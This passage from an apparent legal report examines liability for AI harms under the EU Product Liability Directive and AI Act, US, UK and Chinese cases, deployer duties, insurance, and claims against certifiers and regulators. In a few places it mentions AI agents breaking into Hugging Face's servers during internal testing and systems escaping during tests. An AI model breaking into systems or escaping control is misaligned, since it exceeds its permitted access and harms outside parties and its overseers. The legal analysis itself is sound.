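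The Commission could reasonably answer that Article 55 applies before release. The article requires developers to manage systemic risks from a model's "development" as well as its sale and use, and "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Stanciuc's sources suggest that officials may take this view and treat the break-ins as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Some agents in the Hugging Face attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and the exemption would be harder to invoke for them if OpenAI had already released that model in the EU. But the break-ins happened before the Commission gained the power to impose fines in August, which may give both companies another argument.

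### A proposal for compulsory testing

In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a US law that would require more than reporting. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside the companies. Under the proposal, the government could block risky training, and a developer would wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause in AI development.

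David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). The phrase means that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, and the worry is reasonable. A company with billions of dollars in revenue can pay for outside tests and withstand a delay more easily than a new competitor can. Compulsory waiting periods might also help whichever company is ahead when they begin, and the leading developers employ many of the experts a regulator would consult.

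These are good reasons to design the law carefully, but they don't show that developers should test their own models. Lawmakers could exempt smaller developers, as California does, though a small company with a dangerous model would then escape the tests. They could also publish the criteria, have the regulator choose the testers and let developers appeal to a court. A company that fears favouritism should prefer a written law to actions like the government's in June, which kept two models off the market and offered none of these protections.

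The law would still depend on imperfect tests. If a tester shows that a model can help build a biological weapon, a government has strong grounds to intervene, but good behavior from a model that suspects it is being tested is weak evidence that it is safe. Officials could therefore defend blocking a model after a bad result more easily than approving one after a good result, and a developer should not be able to use such an approval to protect itself in court.

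## When a system causes harm: claims against developers and deployers

Suppose a robot lawnmower runs over a child's foot. Its camera and software should have recognised the child and stopped the blades. The family can easily prove the injury, but not why the software failed. The images may be on the manufacturer's servers, another company may have trained the vision model, and an update may have replaced the version that was running that day. Even an expert with a copy of the model might not be able to explain a particular decision.

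The family ordinarily has to prove a defect and a causal link to win compensation, and the manufacturer may argue that the lens was dirty or that a parent ignored the instructions. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) gives claimants access to evidence and lets courts presume some of what claimants cannot prove, but only for certain kinds of harm.

### What the Product Liability Directive covers

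The directive replaces one from 1985 and keeps its basic rule, strict liability for defective products. The adopted text, *Liability for defective products* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2024), defines software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, resolving a long-standing dispute over whether it is one. AI developers count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone develops or supplies it commercially, but a company that builds it into a product for sale is liable for the software's defects.

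Information is not a product under the directive, which complicates claims over a chatbot's answers. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its column wrongly told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The developer of a chatbot that gave the same advice could cite that ruling. The injured user would reply that the defect is in the software that produces dangerous advice, not in one piece of text. The user seems to have the better argument, since a developer can test and change how its model answers a whole class of questions, but courts still have to decide.

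The new rules cover products that companies first supply or use commercially in the EU after 8 December 2026. Many guides give 9 December, the date in the original text, but the Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) corrected it in May. The original wording would have left products first sold on 9 December under neither the old directive nor the new one. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantially modified product counts as new, even if the change comes from an update or from the system's own learning. A chatbot launched in 2025 could therefore come under the new rules after a major update.

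Only people can claim, not companies, and only for:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, except the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use professionally.

If one of these has happened, compensation also covers the financial consequences, such as medical bills and lost income. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. The directive gives no claim for financial loss alone, discrimination or breaches of privacy, so it doesn't cover an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool or a customer whose AI agent pays the wrong person. Hugging Face couldn't have used it either after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, because companies can't claim under it. These claimants have to rely on contract, negligence, equality or data protection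 law, all of which the directive leaves in place. Many of the uses that the AI Act treats as high-risk, including hiring, credit scoring and exams, mostly cause harm that the directive doesn't cover.

### Which countries have adopted it

The directive works through national laws, which all 27 member states had to bring into force by 9 December 2026. In late summer, the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, 12 states had draft laws and seven had taken first steps. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

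Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October, according to *Neue Produkthaftung*, a guide for small businesses (Januschewsky, 2026). As of 4 December, Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

If a state is late in writing the directive into national law, claimants have a problem, because a person normally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. The court must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as the wording of that law allows. It might well read "product" to include software, but it would find it harder to add a new set of presumptions. A claimant who loses because the state was late may have a claim against the state.

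### Who the family can sue

The family can sue either the mower's manufacturer or the company whose faulty vision model made the mower defective, or both. Each is liable for the full amount, so the family doesn't have to divide the blame between them. A company that sells another firm's mower under its own brand also counts as a manufacturer.

If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the family can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. Where neither exists, the company that stores and ships the mower can be liable. A shop is liable only if it fails to name its supplier, or a responsible company in the EU, within a month of the family's request. The same rule covers an online marketplace that appears to consumers to be the seller. These provisions work less well when a foreign developer supplies software directly over the internet, because there may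 be no importer or warehouse. Unless the developer has an authorised representative, the injured person may have to enforce a judgment abroad.

A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, then supplies it to others, takes on the manufacturer's liability. It can avoid this liability by proving that the defect was in a part it did not change. That may be difficult if the company retrained a model, since retraining for one purpose can also affect unrelated behaviour.

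The directive's definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A factory that writes software for its own robots and uses it commercially could therefore be liable to a visitor whom a robot injures. Januschewsky advises readers that using software only internally does not make them manufacturers, which is right for a business that buys a tool but not for one that develops its own.

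### What makes an AI system defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court considers how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could foreseeably use or misuse it, who it is for, and whether it can keep learning after sale. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable when that behaviour hurts someone. It can't avoid liability by listing every conceivable danger in the instructions.

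Article 7 does not specify how many mistakes an AI system may make. No vision model recognises every child in every position. A court could decide that people expect a mower to be as good as an attentive human, as good as competing mowers, or never to cut a person. The strictest standard seems reasonable for a blade near children, because the manufacturer could add a physical guard. A chatbot that answers questions about medicines has no equivalent safeguard, and its users are likely to disagree about what they were entitled to expect. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective, although it may show what was possible.

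A court may also find a product defective because it belongs to the same production series as one already proven defective. The rule could matter more for software than for hardware, since every copy of a version is the same. If one family proves that version 4.2 fails to recognise children lying down, other families with that version should find their cases much easier to prove.

### Getting the evidence

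Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible. The family might ask for the camera images, the software version, the test results for children and any reports of similar accidents. The court can require the manufacturer to compile the material and present it in an understandable form. It must limit disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, and can protect trade secrets, for instance by restricting who sees the documents. The manufacturer can also ask the family for evidence, such as the mower itself.

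National laws may make this right stronger or weaker. Denmark's draft expressly lets courts order a company to produce new documents from existing information, according to a survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026). Finland's draft lets courts order only how a company presents existing evidence, and it rules out fines for refusing. That limit is hard to reconcile with the directive's recitals, which expressly include newly compiled documents. But if a manufacturer refused, the court would still presume that its product was defective.

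Refusing to disclose evidence is one of five situations in which Article 10 tells courts to presume part of the claimant's case.

| What has happened or what the claimant shows | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The manufacturer fails to disclose evidence as required | The product is defective |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product is defective |
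| An obvious malfunction caused the harm during foreseeable use | The product is defective |
| The product is defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and a defect or causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The directive's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes. A mower driving over a motionless child in daylight probably qualifies too. A chatbot giving a plausible but dangerously wrong dose does not, because only an expert would see the error.

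The presumption based on excessive difficulty may matter most in such cases. Judges decide case by case whether proof is too difficult, and the recitals name machine learning as a relevant factor. The claimant must give reasons but doesn't have to explain how the AI works or how its workings make proof difficult. The claimant then only has to show that a defect, or its role in the harm, is likely.

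This will help claimants more in some countries than in others. Where courts normally demand a high degree of probability, as Germany's do, "likely" is a much easier test. Irish courts already decide civil cases on the balance of probabilities, so the presumption may add little there. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish drafts use less demanding language than "excessive difficulties", and that this may conflict with the directive, which generally bars states from being more or less generous than its text.

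Disproving a defect in a neural network is also difficult, as manufacturers could fairly object, but they can prepare for it. A company that has kept the images and the exact software version can rerun the scene and show whether the mower recognised the child. It will find it hard to rebut a presumption if it has deleted both, so the rule gives companies a reason to keep good records.

### Defences and time limits

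A manufacturer usually escapes liability if it shows that the defect probably didn't exist when it sold the product. Under Article 11, this defence does not cover defects that come from software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer keeps control for as long as it can supply updates. If a faulty update in the mower's third summer causes the accident, the manufacturer is liable as if it had sold the mower with that defect. If the owner neglected to install an update that would have prevented the accident, the court may reduce or refuse the owner's own compensation. A hacker's involvement does not reduce the manufacturer's liability if the product was defective.

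AI developers are most likely to use the development-risk defence, under which a manufacturer is not liable if nobody could have discovered the defect using the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge available while the product was under its control. The outcome depends on how specifically a court describes the defect. If a vision model fails to detect a child in a striped shirt beside a hedge, a court could describe the defect generally, as a tendency to miss people in unusual positions. Researchers have long known about that tendency, so the defence would fail. Perhaps nobody could have predicted the exact error, but if courts described defects that specifically, the defence would succeed for almost any AI error. The general description seems closer to the directive's purpose, since its recitals keep manufacturers liable for products designed with the ability to develop unexpected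 behaviour.

States can drop the defence. Covington reports that Finland's draft drops it, while Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and several others keep it, some with exceptions. A family could therefore win a case in Finland that it would lose in Germany.

Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a liable company. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years where an injury was slow to appear. Ordinary updates don't restart the ten years, but a substantial modification does.

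### What a CE mark or certificate proves in court

In court, a CE mark proves little except that the manufacturer declared its product compliant. If a notified body examined the product, its certificate is better evidence, but the family's lawyer will ask which version it examined, against which requirements, and whether anyone tested the mower on children lying down. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how the manufacturer manages AI, so it is even weaker evidence of what one mower did.

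Under the directive, the court presumes a defect if the family shows that the mower broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such injuries. The court also takes into account proof that the manufacturer followed every rule, but presumes nothing in its favour. Compliance is a complete defence only if complying caused the defect, for example if a regulation prescribed a blade guard that trapped the child's foot. Such cases will be rare under the AI Act, because developers choose their own accuracy thresholds. The directive also has no safe harbour like the one some US legislators proposed for certified developers. In the United States, federal approval can block some claims over medical devices.

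A developer's breach of the AI Act may help claimants a great deal once the requirements for high-risk systems apply. A claimant could argue that a system without the required logs should be presumed defective, and the recitals support this. A missing signature on a form would probably not be enough, because the breached requirement must protect against the kind of damage that occurred.

Certificates matter more in negligence cases, but they can also hurt the company that holds them. If the assessor warned about children lying on grass and the manufacturer released the mower anyway, the assessor's report becomes the claimant's best evidence.

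### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

The European Commission had planned a second law for the harms that product liability leaves out. It proposed the AI Liability Directive in September 2022 to help people who sue for negligence or other fault under national law.

Suppose a school uses software to score exams and ignores the instruction that a teacher must check handwritten answers, and a student loses a university place because of a wrong mark. Under the proposal, the student would still have had to prove that the school broke a duty of care and that the wrong mark caused the loss. But the court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about the high-risk system. If the school's carelessness was reasonably likely to have influenced the mark, the court would have presumed that it did. The proposal would not have created strict liability or changed which losses national law compensates.

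The Commission announced in early 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes the withdrawal as part of a drive to simplify EU law and make the bloc more competitive.

The European Parliament returned to AI liability on 22 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins by AI agents. Alex Agius Saliba, for the Socialists and Democrats, called the directive's withdrawal "a big mistake" and asked for the directive to be reinstated. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to a phone charger: if one exploded at home, everyone would hold the manufacturer liable. Van Sparrentak wants a liability act that also covers testing and development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a similar idea for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on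 their own.

Arba Kokalari, a centre-right Swedish member who led Parliament's work on the Digital Omnibus, answered that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook and that Europe needs less regulation. Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, had also repeatedly called the act sufficient to deal with autonomous agents. But Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, told Jahangir that the members who see gaps in the law include Axel Voss, a German who is also on the centre-right.

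The Product Liability Directive already covers a phone charger that explodes and a robot that injures someone, so the charger is a poor example of a gap in the law. The argument for a gap is stronger for harm to companies, purely financial losses and systems that escape during tests. A developer has a defence under the directive if it proves that it never put the system on the market or into service, and this may apply to a system that is still being tested internally.

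Kokalari's answer does not deal with those cases either. The AI Act fines developers, but the money doesn't go to the victims. Opponents could make a more persuasive argument that legislators should wait, because companies will soon face new product liability rules that no court has yet interpreted. That is a reasonable argument against a broad new law. It is weaker against a narrow law that makes developers pay for damage their agents do to outsiders during tests, because those outsiders did not agree to the risk and could do little to avoid it.

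### The United States: is a chatbot a product?

In the United States, product liability comes mainly from state law, and courts have traditionally applied it to physical goods, not to services or ideas. Two lawsuits over teenagers' suicides have tested whether a chatbot counts as a product.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, Megan Garcia sued the company behind Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. Garcia alleged that her 14-year-old son had become harmfully dependent on the app's chatbots before his death. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned defects in its design, such as a failure to check users' ages, but not where they concerned the ideas or expressions in the conversations. The judge also declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally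 protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had heard the evidence or an appeal court had reviewed the ruling.

In *Raine v. OpenAI*, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in a California court in August 2025. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged their son's suicide and that OpenAI had released the model without adequate safeguards. OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, arguing that the boy had misused the service and got around its protections, and that ChatGPT had directed him to sources of help more than 100 times. The case was still pending in early 2026.

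The distinction in *Garcia* resembles the EU's line between software and information, and it may be hard to maintain. If a chatbot keeps a distressed teenager talking for hours, its design prolongs the conversation, but its words are what affect the teenager. Claimants will attribute the harm to a design fault, while developers will say it came from speech. These families had one advantage over the family with the mower, because they could read the conversations. Their main difficulty is proving causation, since a developer can point to everything else happening in the person's life.

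US claimants also have stronger powers to obtain evidence than most European claimants, since each side can demand documents and question witnesses under oath before trial. Since January 2026, California has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that something else caused it.

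### The United Kingdom and China

The United Kingdom's Consumer Protection Act 1987 implemented the EU's old product liability directive and remains in force after Brexit. It imposes strict liability for defective "goods". That term clearly covers a mower and the software inside it, but may not cover a downloaded app. The claimant has to prove the defect and the causal link without the EU's new presumptions. A person injured by a standalone chatbot might therefore have to prove negligence. Britain has separate rules for driverless cars, under which the insurer pays the victim first.

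The Law Commission, the independent body that recommends legal reforms in England and Wales, began a review of product liability in 2025 and planned to publish a consultation paper in the second half of 2026. Software and AI are among the review's main subjects. Northern Ireland, however, must implement the new EU directive by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Transposition Time*. Someone harmed by an app could then have a strict liability claim in Belfast but not in London.

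A Chinese court has gone further in treating AI as a service. In 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked a chatbot about a university campus and received false information. When Liang objected, the chatbot generated replies insisting the information was correct, promising 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggesting a lawsuit in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan.

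The court rejected the claim. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot make promises, and that the company had not authorised the promise in this case. It also classified the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove that the company was at fault. The company had warned users about errors and taken reasonable technical steps to reduce them, and Liang had not proved that the answer caused any actual loss.

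The result seems right on those facts, since almost nobody would rely on a chatbot's offer to pay them. The classification is more troubling because, if Chinese courts apply it to physical injuries, a developer that took ordinary precautions could owe nothing, while an EU developer with the same system might have to pay. But other Chinese courts do not have to follow the decision, and a claim for a serious injury could be decided differently.

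### When the deployer is responsible

The result can be different when a company uses a chatbot to answer its own customers and the answer is false. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot told Moffatt to buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

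In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation by its website chatbot. The tribunal understood Air Canada to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected that argument. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and that customers had no reason to trust one page more than another. Moffatt received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

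The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. Air Canada chose to use the chatbot, saved money on staff, and could have checked the chatbot's answers. Moffatt also had an easier case than most people harmed by AI. A screenshot recorded the chatbot's words, the loss was the difference between two fares, and nobody had to explain why the model made the mistake. Liang had not proven a loss, and had sued the maker of a general chatbot that had no fares or policies of its own.

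Deployers can also be negligent in how they use a system that works properly. If a city council runs the robot mower in a park at lunchtime, although the manual says to keep children away, an injured child could sue the council even if the mower has no defect. The claimant must prove that a reasonable operator would have acted differently and that this would have prevented the injury. That is often easier than proving a defect in a model, because the evidence concerns people's decisions, such as who read the manual and who decided to mow at lunchtime. A developer may sometimes share the deployer's legal role. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a US court let a job applicant pursue a software vendor as the employers' agent.

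Article 26 of the AI Act will give European courts a clearer idea of what to expect from a deployer. An organisation that uses a high-risk system must:

- follow the instructions;
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and representative;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and inform the developer and the authorities;
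- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell employees before it uses the system on them, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them.

The article creates no right to compensation, but a court could treat a breach as evidence of carelessness. The school that skipped the teacher's check would have broken the first duty and perhaps the second. For most uses, these duties start in December 2027. The student would still have to prove under national law that the breach led to the wrong mark. The right to sue may last for years, but the school may lawfully delete its logs after six months unless another law requires it to keep them longer, so the student has reason to act quickly.

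### How contracts and insurance move the loss

The company that compensates the victim often tries to recover the money from someone else. Under Article 15 of the Product Liability Directive, no contract can limit what a manufacturer owes an injured person. But companies may divide the cost among themselves, usually through an indemnity, a promise to cover another party's losses.

Suppose a court awards the child €400,000 and the vision model was at fault. The manufacturer pays, then seeks reimbursement from the software company. If their contract limits the software company's liability to a year's fees of €50,000, the manufacturer bears the other €350,000. If the software company was a small business and the manufacturer waived its right to recover anything, the manufacturer bears the full €400,000. The child receives €400,000 either way, if the manufacturer can pay.

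Customers who buy AI tools should check which claims an indemnity covers. Microsoft and OpenAI promise to defend many business customers against copyright claims over their models' output, but that promise would not cover injuries caused by a customer's chatbot. Contracts can also leave a loss with the user where no strict liability rule prevents it. JPMorgan Chase warned in October 2026 that customers who give their login details to an AI agent will bear the resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). Since the directive doesn't cover lost money, those customers would have to claim under contract, negligence or payment law.

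Insurers have begun to withdraw cover for harm caused by AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for many US insurers, has offered clauses for general liability policies that exclude injuries and damage arising from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several types of professional and management cover, which would remove claims connected with almost any use of AI. Insurers can choose whether to use these clauses, so two companies with apparently similar policies may have very different protection.

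What an exclusion covers depends on its exact wording. An exclusion for generative AI might not affect the mower, whose software recognises images rather than creating them, but it could remove cover for a shop's chatbot. Reed Smith advises companies to check their product liability, cyber and professional policies against the new directive, including cover for lost data and psychological injury. A company that finds an exclusion may need a special policy for AI errors, which some insurers sell.

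Insurers are understandably cautious, because a faulty model can make the same mistake for thousands of customers on the same day, and insurers depend on most of their clients not claiming at once. But if a small developer has no insurance and goes bankrupt, a claimant can win in court and receive nothing. The directive does not require developers to carry insurance, but it lets member states set up compensation schemes for such victims. The Commission must report on the availability of insurance when it reviews the directive in 2030.

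| Who is sued | Legal basis | What the claimant must prove | What the defendant can prove in reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer, manufacturer or importer in the EU, for injury, property damage or lost private data | Strict liability under the Product Liability Directive, through national law | Damage, defect and causal link, with help from disclosure and presumptions | That a presumption is wrong, or that a defence applies |
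| Developer in the EU, for financial loss or discrimination | National contract, negligence or equality law | Usually a breach of duty, a loss and a causal link; equality law may ease the proof | That it met its duty or did not cause the loss |
| Developer in the United States | State product liability or negligence law | That the app is a product with a defect, or that the company was careless, and that this caused the harm | Another cause or misuse, but in California not the AI's autonomy |
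| Developer in the United Kingdom | Consumer Protection Act 1987 for goods; otherwise negligence | Damage, defect and causal link under the act; carelessness in negligence | Under the act, that nobody could have discovered the defect at the time |
| Developer of a chatbot in China, if courts follow the Hangzhou ruling | Fault under the Civil Code | Fault, actual loss and a causal link | That it warned users and took reasonable precautions |
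| Deployer that gives customers false information, as in *Moffatt* | Negligent misrepresentation | A careless false statement, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss | That it took reasonable care to make the information accurate |
| Deployer of a high-risk system in the EU | National negligence or contract law, with Article 26 as evidence of the expected care from December 2027 | A breach of duty, a loss and a causal link | That it followed the instructions and supervised the system properly |

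## When the check itself failed: claims against certifiers and regulators

If the company that caused an injury is bankrupt or out of reach, the injured person may seek compensation from the private certifier or government agency that approved the product. The EU's Product Liability Directive doesn't make certifiers or regulators liable, so the claimant ordinarily has to prove fault under national law. No court has yet decided such a claim over an AI system, so the rules come from cases about breast implants, aircraft, ships, vaccines and banks.

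### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold silicone breast implants around the world. EU law required a notified body to approve its quality system, so PIP hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland. TÜV approved the system in 1997 and renewed its approval three times. In March 2004 it also certified the implants' design, which specified a medical gel made by Nusil.

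From October 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved gel. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, and PIP went into liquidation two weeks later. A court convicted the company's managers of fraud in 2016. The implants could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation, so health authorities advised women to have the implants removed. According to the French medical newspaper Le Quotidien du Médecin, the fraud affected about 30,000 women in France and tens of thousands elsewhere. TÜV had checked PIP's premises 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach.

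PIP's employees knew when the auditors were coming and hid the unapproved gel beforehand. They also deleted purchases of that gel from the company's database but left the records of Nusil gel unaltered. According to the judgment of France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), PIP bought no Nusil gel in 2004, yet made about 20,000 implants, as many as in the three previous years together. TÜV's auditors, who checked the purchasing department that November, could have exposed the fraud by comparing gel purchases with implant production and asking Nusil how much gel it had delivered.

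TÜV argued that the comparison was harder than it sounds, because PIP bought many materials for many products and might have been using old stock, and because auditors normally check samples, not whole accounts. TÜV also said that PIP's implants had ruptured no more often than other makers' until late 2009. These points are fair for an ordinary year, but old stock is a poor explanation for record production with no purchases.

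### The Schmitt ruling

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in 2008 and later had them removed. PIP was insolvent, so Schmitt sued TÜV for €40,000, arguing that checking delivery notes and invoices would have revealed the fraud. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what medical device law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union's official summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), reports that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records. But if it had evidence that a device might not comply, it had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The court also held that the notified body's involvement was meant to protect patients. It left national law to decide when a careless notified body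 owes them compensation, provided that national rules don't make EU-based claims practically impossible or treat them worse than similar domestic ones.

### Different outcomes in Germany and France

Schmitt lost in June 2017, when the German court dismissed the claim because the lower court had found no warning signs that obliged TÜV to do more. German courts had also rejected all the earlier PIP claims against TÜV, according to the National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*. But in February 2020, in a health insurer's case, the Federal Court of Justice held that the rules on notified bodies protect patients and that breaking them can lead to damages. It sent that case back to a lower court. A German claimant can therefore win in principle, but needs evidence of a warning sign.

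French courts ruled both for and against TÜV. In 2013 a commercial court in Toulon ordered it to pay each claimant €3,000, but in 2015 an appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared it. The Cour de cassation quashed the appeal decision in 2018 because, according to a government reply published by the Assemblée nationale, the appeal judges had not asked whether PIP's accounts would have revealed the shortage of Nusil gel. In a separate case in 2017, the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €3,000 to each of about 20,000 claimants, according to Medical Brief's *German agency must pay up for faulty breast implants*.

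In February 2021 the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) became the first appeal court to hold TÜV liable. In May the Paris appeal court also held it liable, but only for September 2006 to April 2010, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin.

The Cour de cassation settled the question of fault in May 2023, upholding the finding that TÜV had failed in its duties of control, prudence and vigilance. TÜV's French subsidiary was also liable, since its auditors had done much of the checking under subcontract. But the court quashed the part of the Aix judgment that blamed TÜV for implants sold since April 2001. The fraud began only in late 2002, and the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. A companion ruling, *Pourvoi n° Z 22-11.541* (2023), also faulted the Paris court for starting TÜV's duty as late as September 2006. The Aix case went to the appeal court in Lyon, and no later ruling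 appears to have settled who receives how much. Women who received implants before November 2004 may get nothing from TÜV.

German and French courts applied the same EU rule to the same fraud. In Schmitt's case, the German courts found nothing that should have made TÜV suspicious, while the French courts treated the missing purchases as a warning sign in records that the auditors acknowledged checking. The French approach seems better, because a certifier should not benefit from overlooking evidence in records it checked.

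### An aircraft and a ship

In England, a claimant must first show that the checker owed them a duty of care. Two appeals reached opposite answers.

| | *Perrett v. Collins* (1998) | *Marc Rich v. Bishop Rock* (1995) |
|---|---|---|
| The check | An inspector certified a home-built aircraft as fit to fly, although its gearbox and propeller allegedly did not match | A surveyor for a ship classification society let a cracked cargo ship continue its voyage after temporary repairs |
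| The harm | The aircraft crashed and injured a passenger | The ship sank with cargo worth about $6 million |
| The claimant's other protection | None arranged in advance | Cargo insurance, and a claim against the shipowner that international rules limited |
| Decision | The inspector and the association behind the inspector owed the passenger a duty of care | The society owed the cargo owners no duty of care |

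The kind of harm was probably the most important difference. Courts protect people's bodies more readily than their property or money. The aircraft also could not legally fly without the inspector's approval. That approval existed to protect people such as the passenger, who could not inspect the gearbox or negotiate a contract. The cargo owners were businesses in a trade that had long divided its losses through contracts and insurance. The judges worried that further liability would upset that division and make classification societies more defensive.

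A patient harmed by a certified AI device would resemble the passenger. A bank that lost money by relying on its fraud detector's certificate would resemble the cargo owners, since it could have bought insurance or negotiated a warranty. The hardest case is an individual who suffers only a financial loss, such as someone refused a loan. That person has no more bargaining power than the passenger, but English courts are much less willing to compensate financial loss than physical injury.

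### Suing a regulator

People can sue the US government only where Congress allows it. The Federal Tort Claims Act permits many claims over officials' negligence but excludes "discretionary functions", meaning decisions that involve judgement based on public policy.

*United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire in an aircraft's toilet that killed most of the people on board. The claimants argued that the waste bin broke fire-safety rules and that the federal aviation agency should not have certified the aircraft. The agency had spot-checked the manufacturer's work instead of inspecting everything, an approach related to the delegation that later failed at Boeing. The Supreme Court rejected the claims because deciding how much to check with limited staff was a policy choice, and the exception for such choices also protected the employees who carried it out.

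*Berkovitz v. United States* (1988) limited the federal government's immunity for discretionary decisions. A baby had caught polio from an oral vaccine, and the family alleged that an agency had licensed the vaccine without receiving test data that the rules required. The Supreme Court let the case proceed because officials have no discretion to ignore a specific, mandatory instruction. The same reasoning would probably protect a federal agency that chose a weak test for an AI system, but not one that skipped a test its own rules required. The claimant would still have to show that a private person would be liable under state law for similar conduct.

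EU law provides a separate basis for claims against member states. In *Francovich* (1991), Italy had failed to implement a directive protecting the wages of workers whose employers went bankrupt. The Court of Justice held that a member state must compensate people for such a failure if the EU rule was meant to give them rights, the rule makes clear what those rights are, and the breach caused their loss. Later cases added that the breach must be sufficiently serious.

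Poor supervision is harder to fit into this test. In *Paul v. Germany* (C-222/02, 2004), savers had lost deposits when a bank collapsed. Germany had introduced deposit insurance late, so they received up to €20,000 each, but they sought the rest from the state because its regulator had supervised the bank badly. The Court of Justice held that the banking directives gave savers no right to have the regulator act, even though protecting savers was one of the directives' aims. Someone who sued a member state for designating an incompetent notified body would face the same objection. The AI Act aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, but after *Paul* that aim is not enough by itself to give individuals a right to competent supervision.

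English courts are also reluctant to hold regulators liable. A public authority normally owes no duty to protect someone from harm by a third party unless it created the danger or took on responsibility for that person. In *Yuen Kun Yeu v. Attorney-General of Hong Kong* (1987), judges in London rejected a claim by savers against the official who had registered a deposit-taking company that later failed. *Perrett* differs because the inspector examined one aircraft and approved it for flight. An official who personally approves a particular AI system would therefore be easier to sue than one who oversees the whole market.

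### How the rules could apply to AI assessors

The statutes on AI assessors mostly leave the assessors' liability to general law. The last column of this table is an inference from the older cases.

| Assessor | Insurance | Immunity | Loss of approval | An injured person's prospects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body under the EU AI Act | Compulsory, unless the member state assumes the liability or does the assessment itself | None in the Act | The national authority can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation | Fair for physical injury if it missed a warning sign |
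| Notified body acting for the AI Office | As for any notified body | None in the Act's rules on notified bodies | As above; the Commission can also withdraw the work immediately | Uncertain, partly because the claimant may not know which court to use |
| Independent verification organisation (IVO) in California | Not required by SB 813 | None | The state agency can suspend or end its designation | Possible for physical injury, poor for financial loss |
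| Frontier auditor in Illinois | Not required by the act | None | No state approval to lose | Poor |

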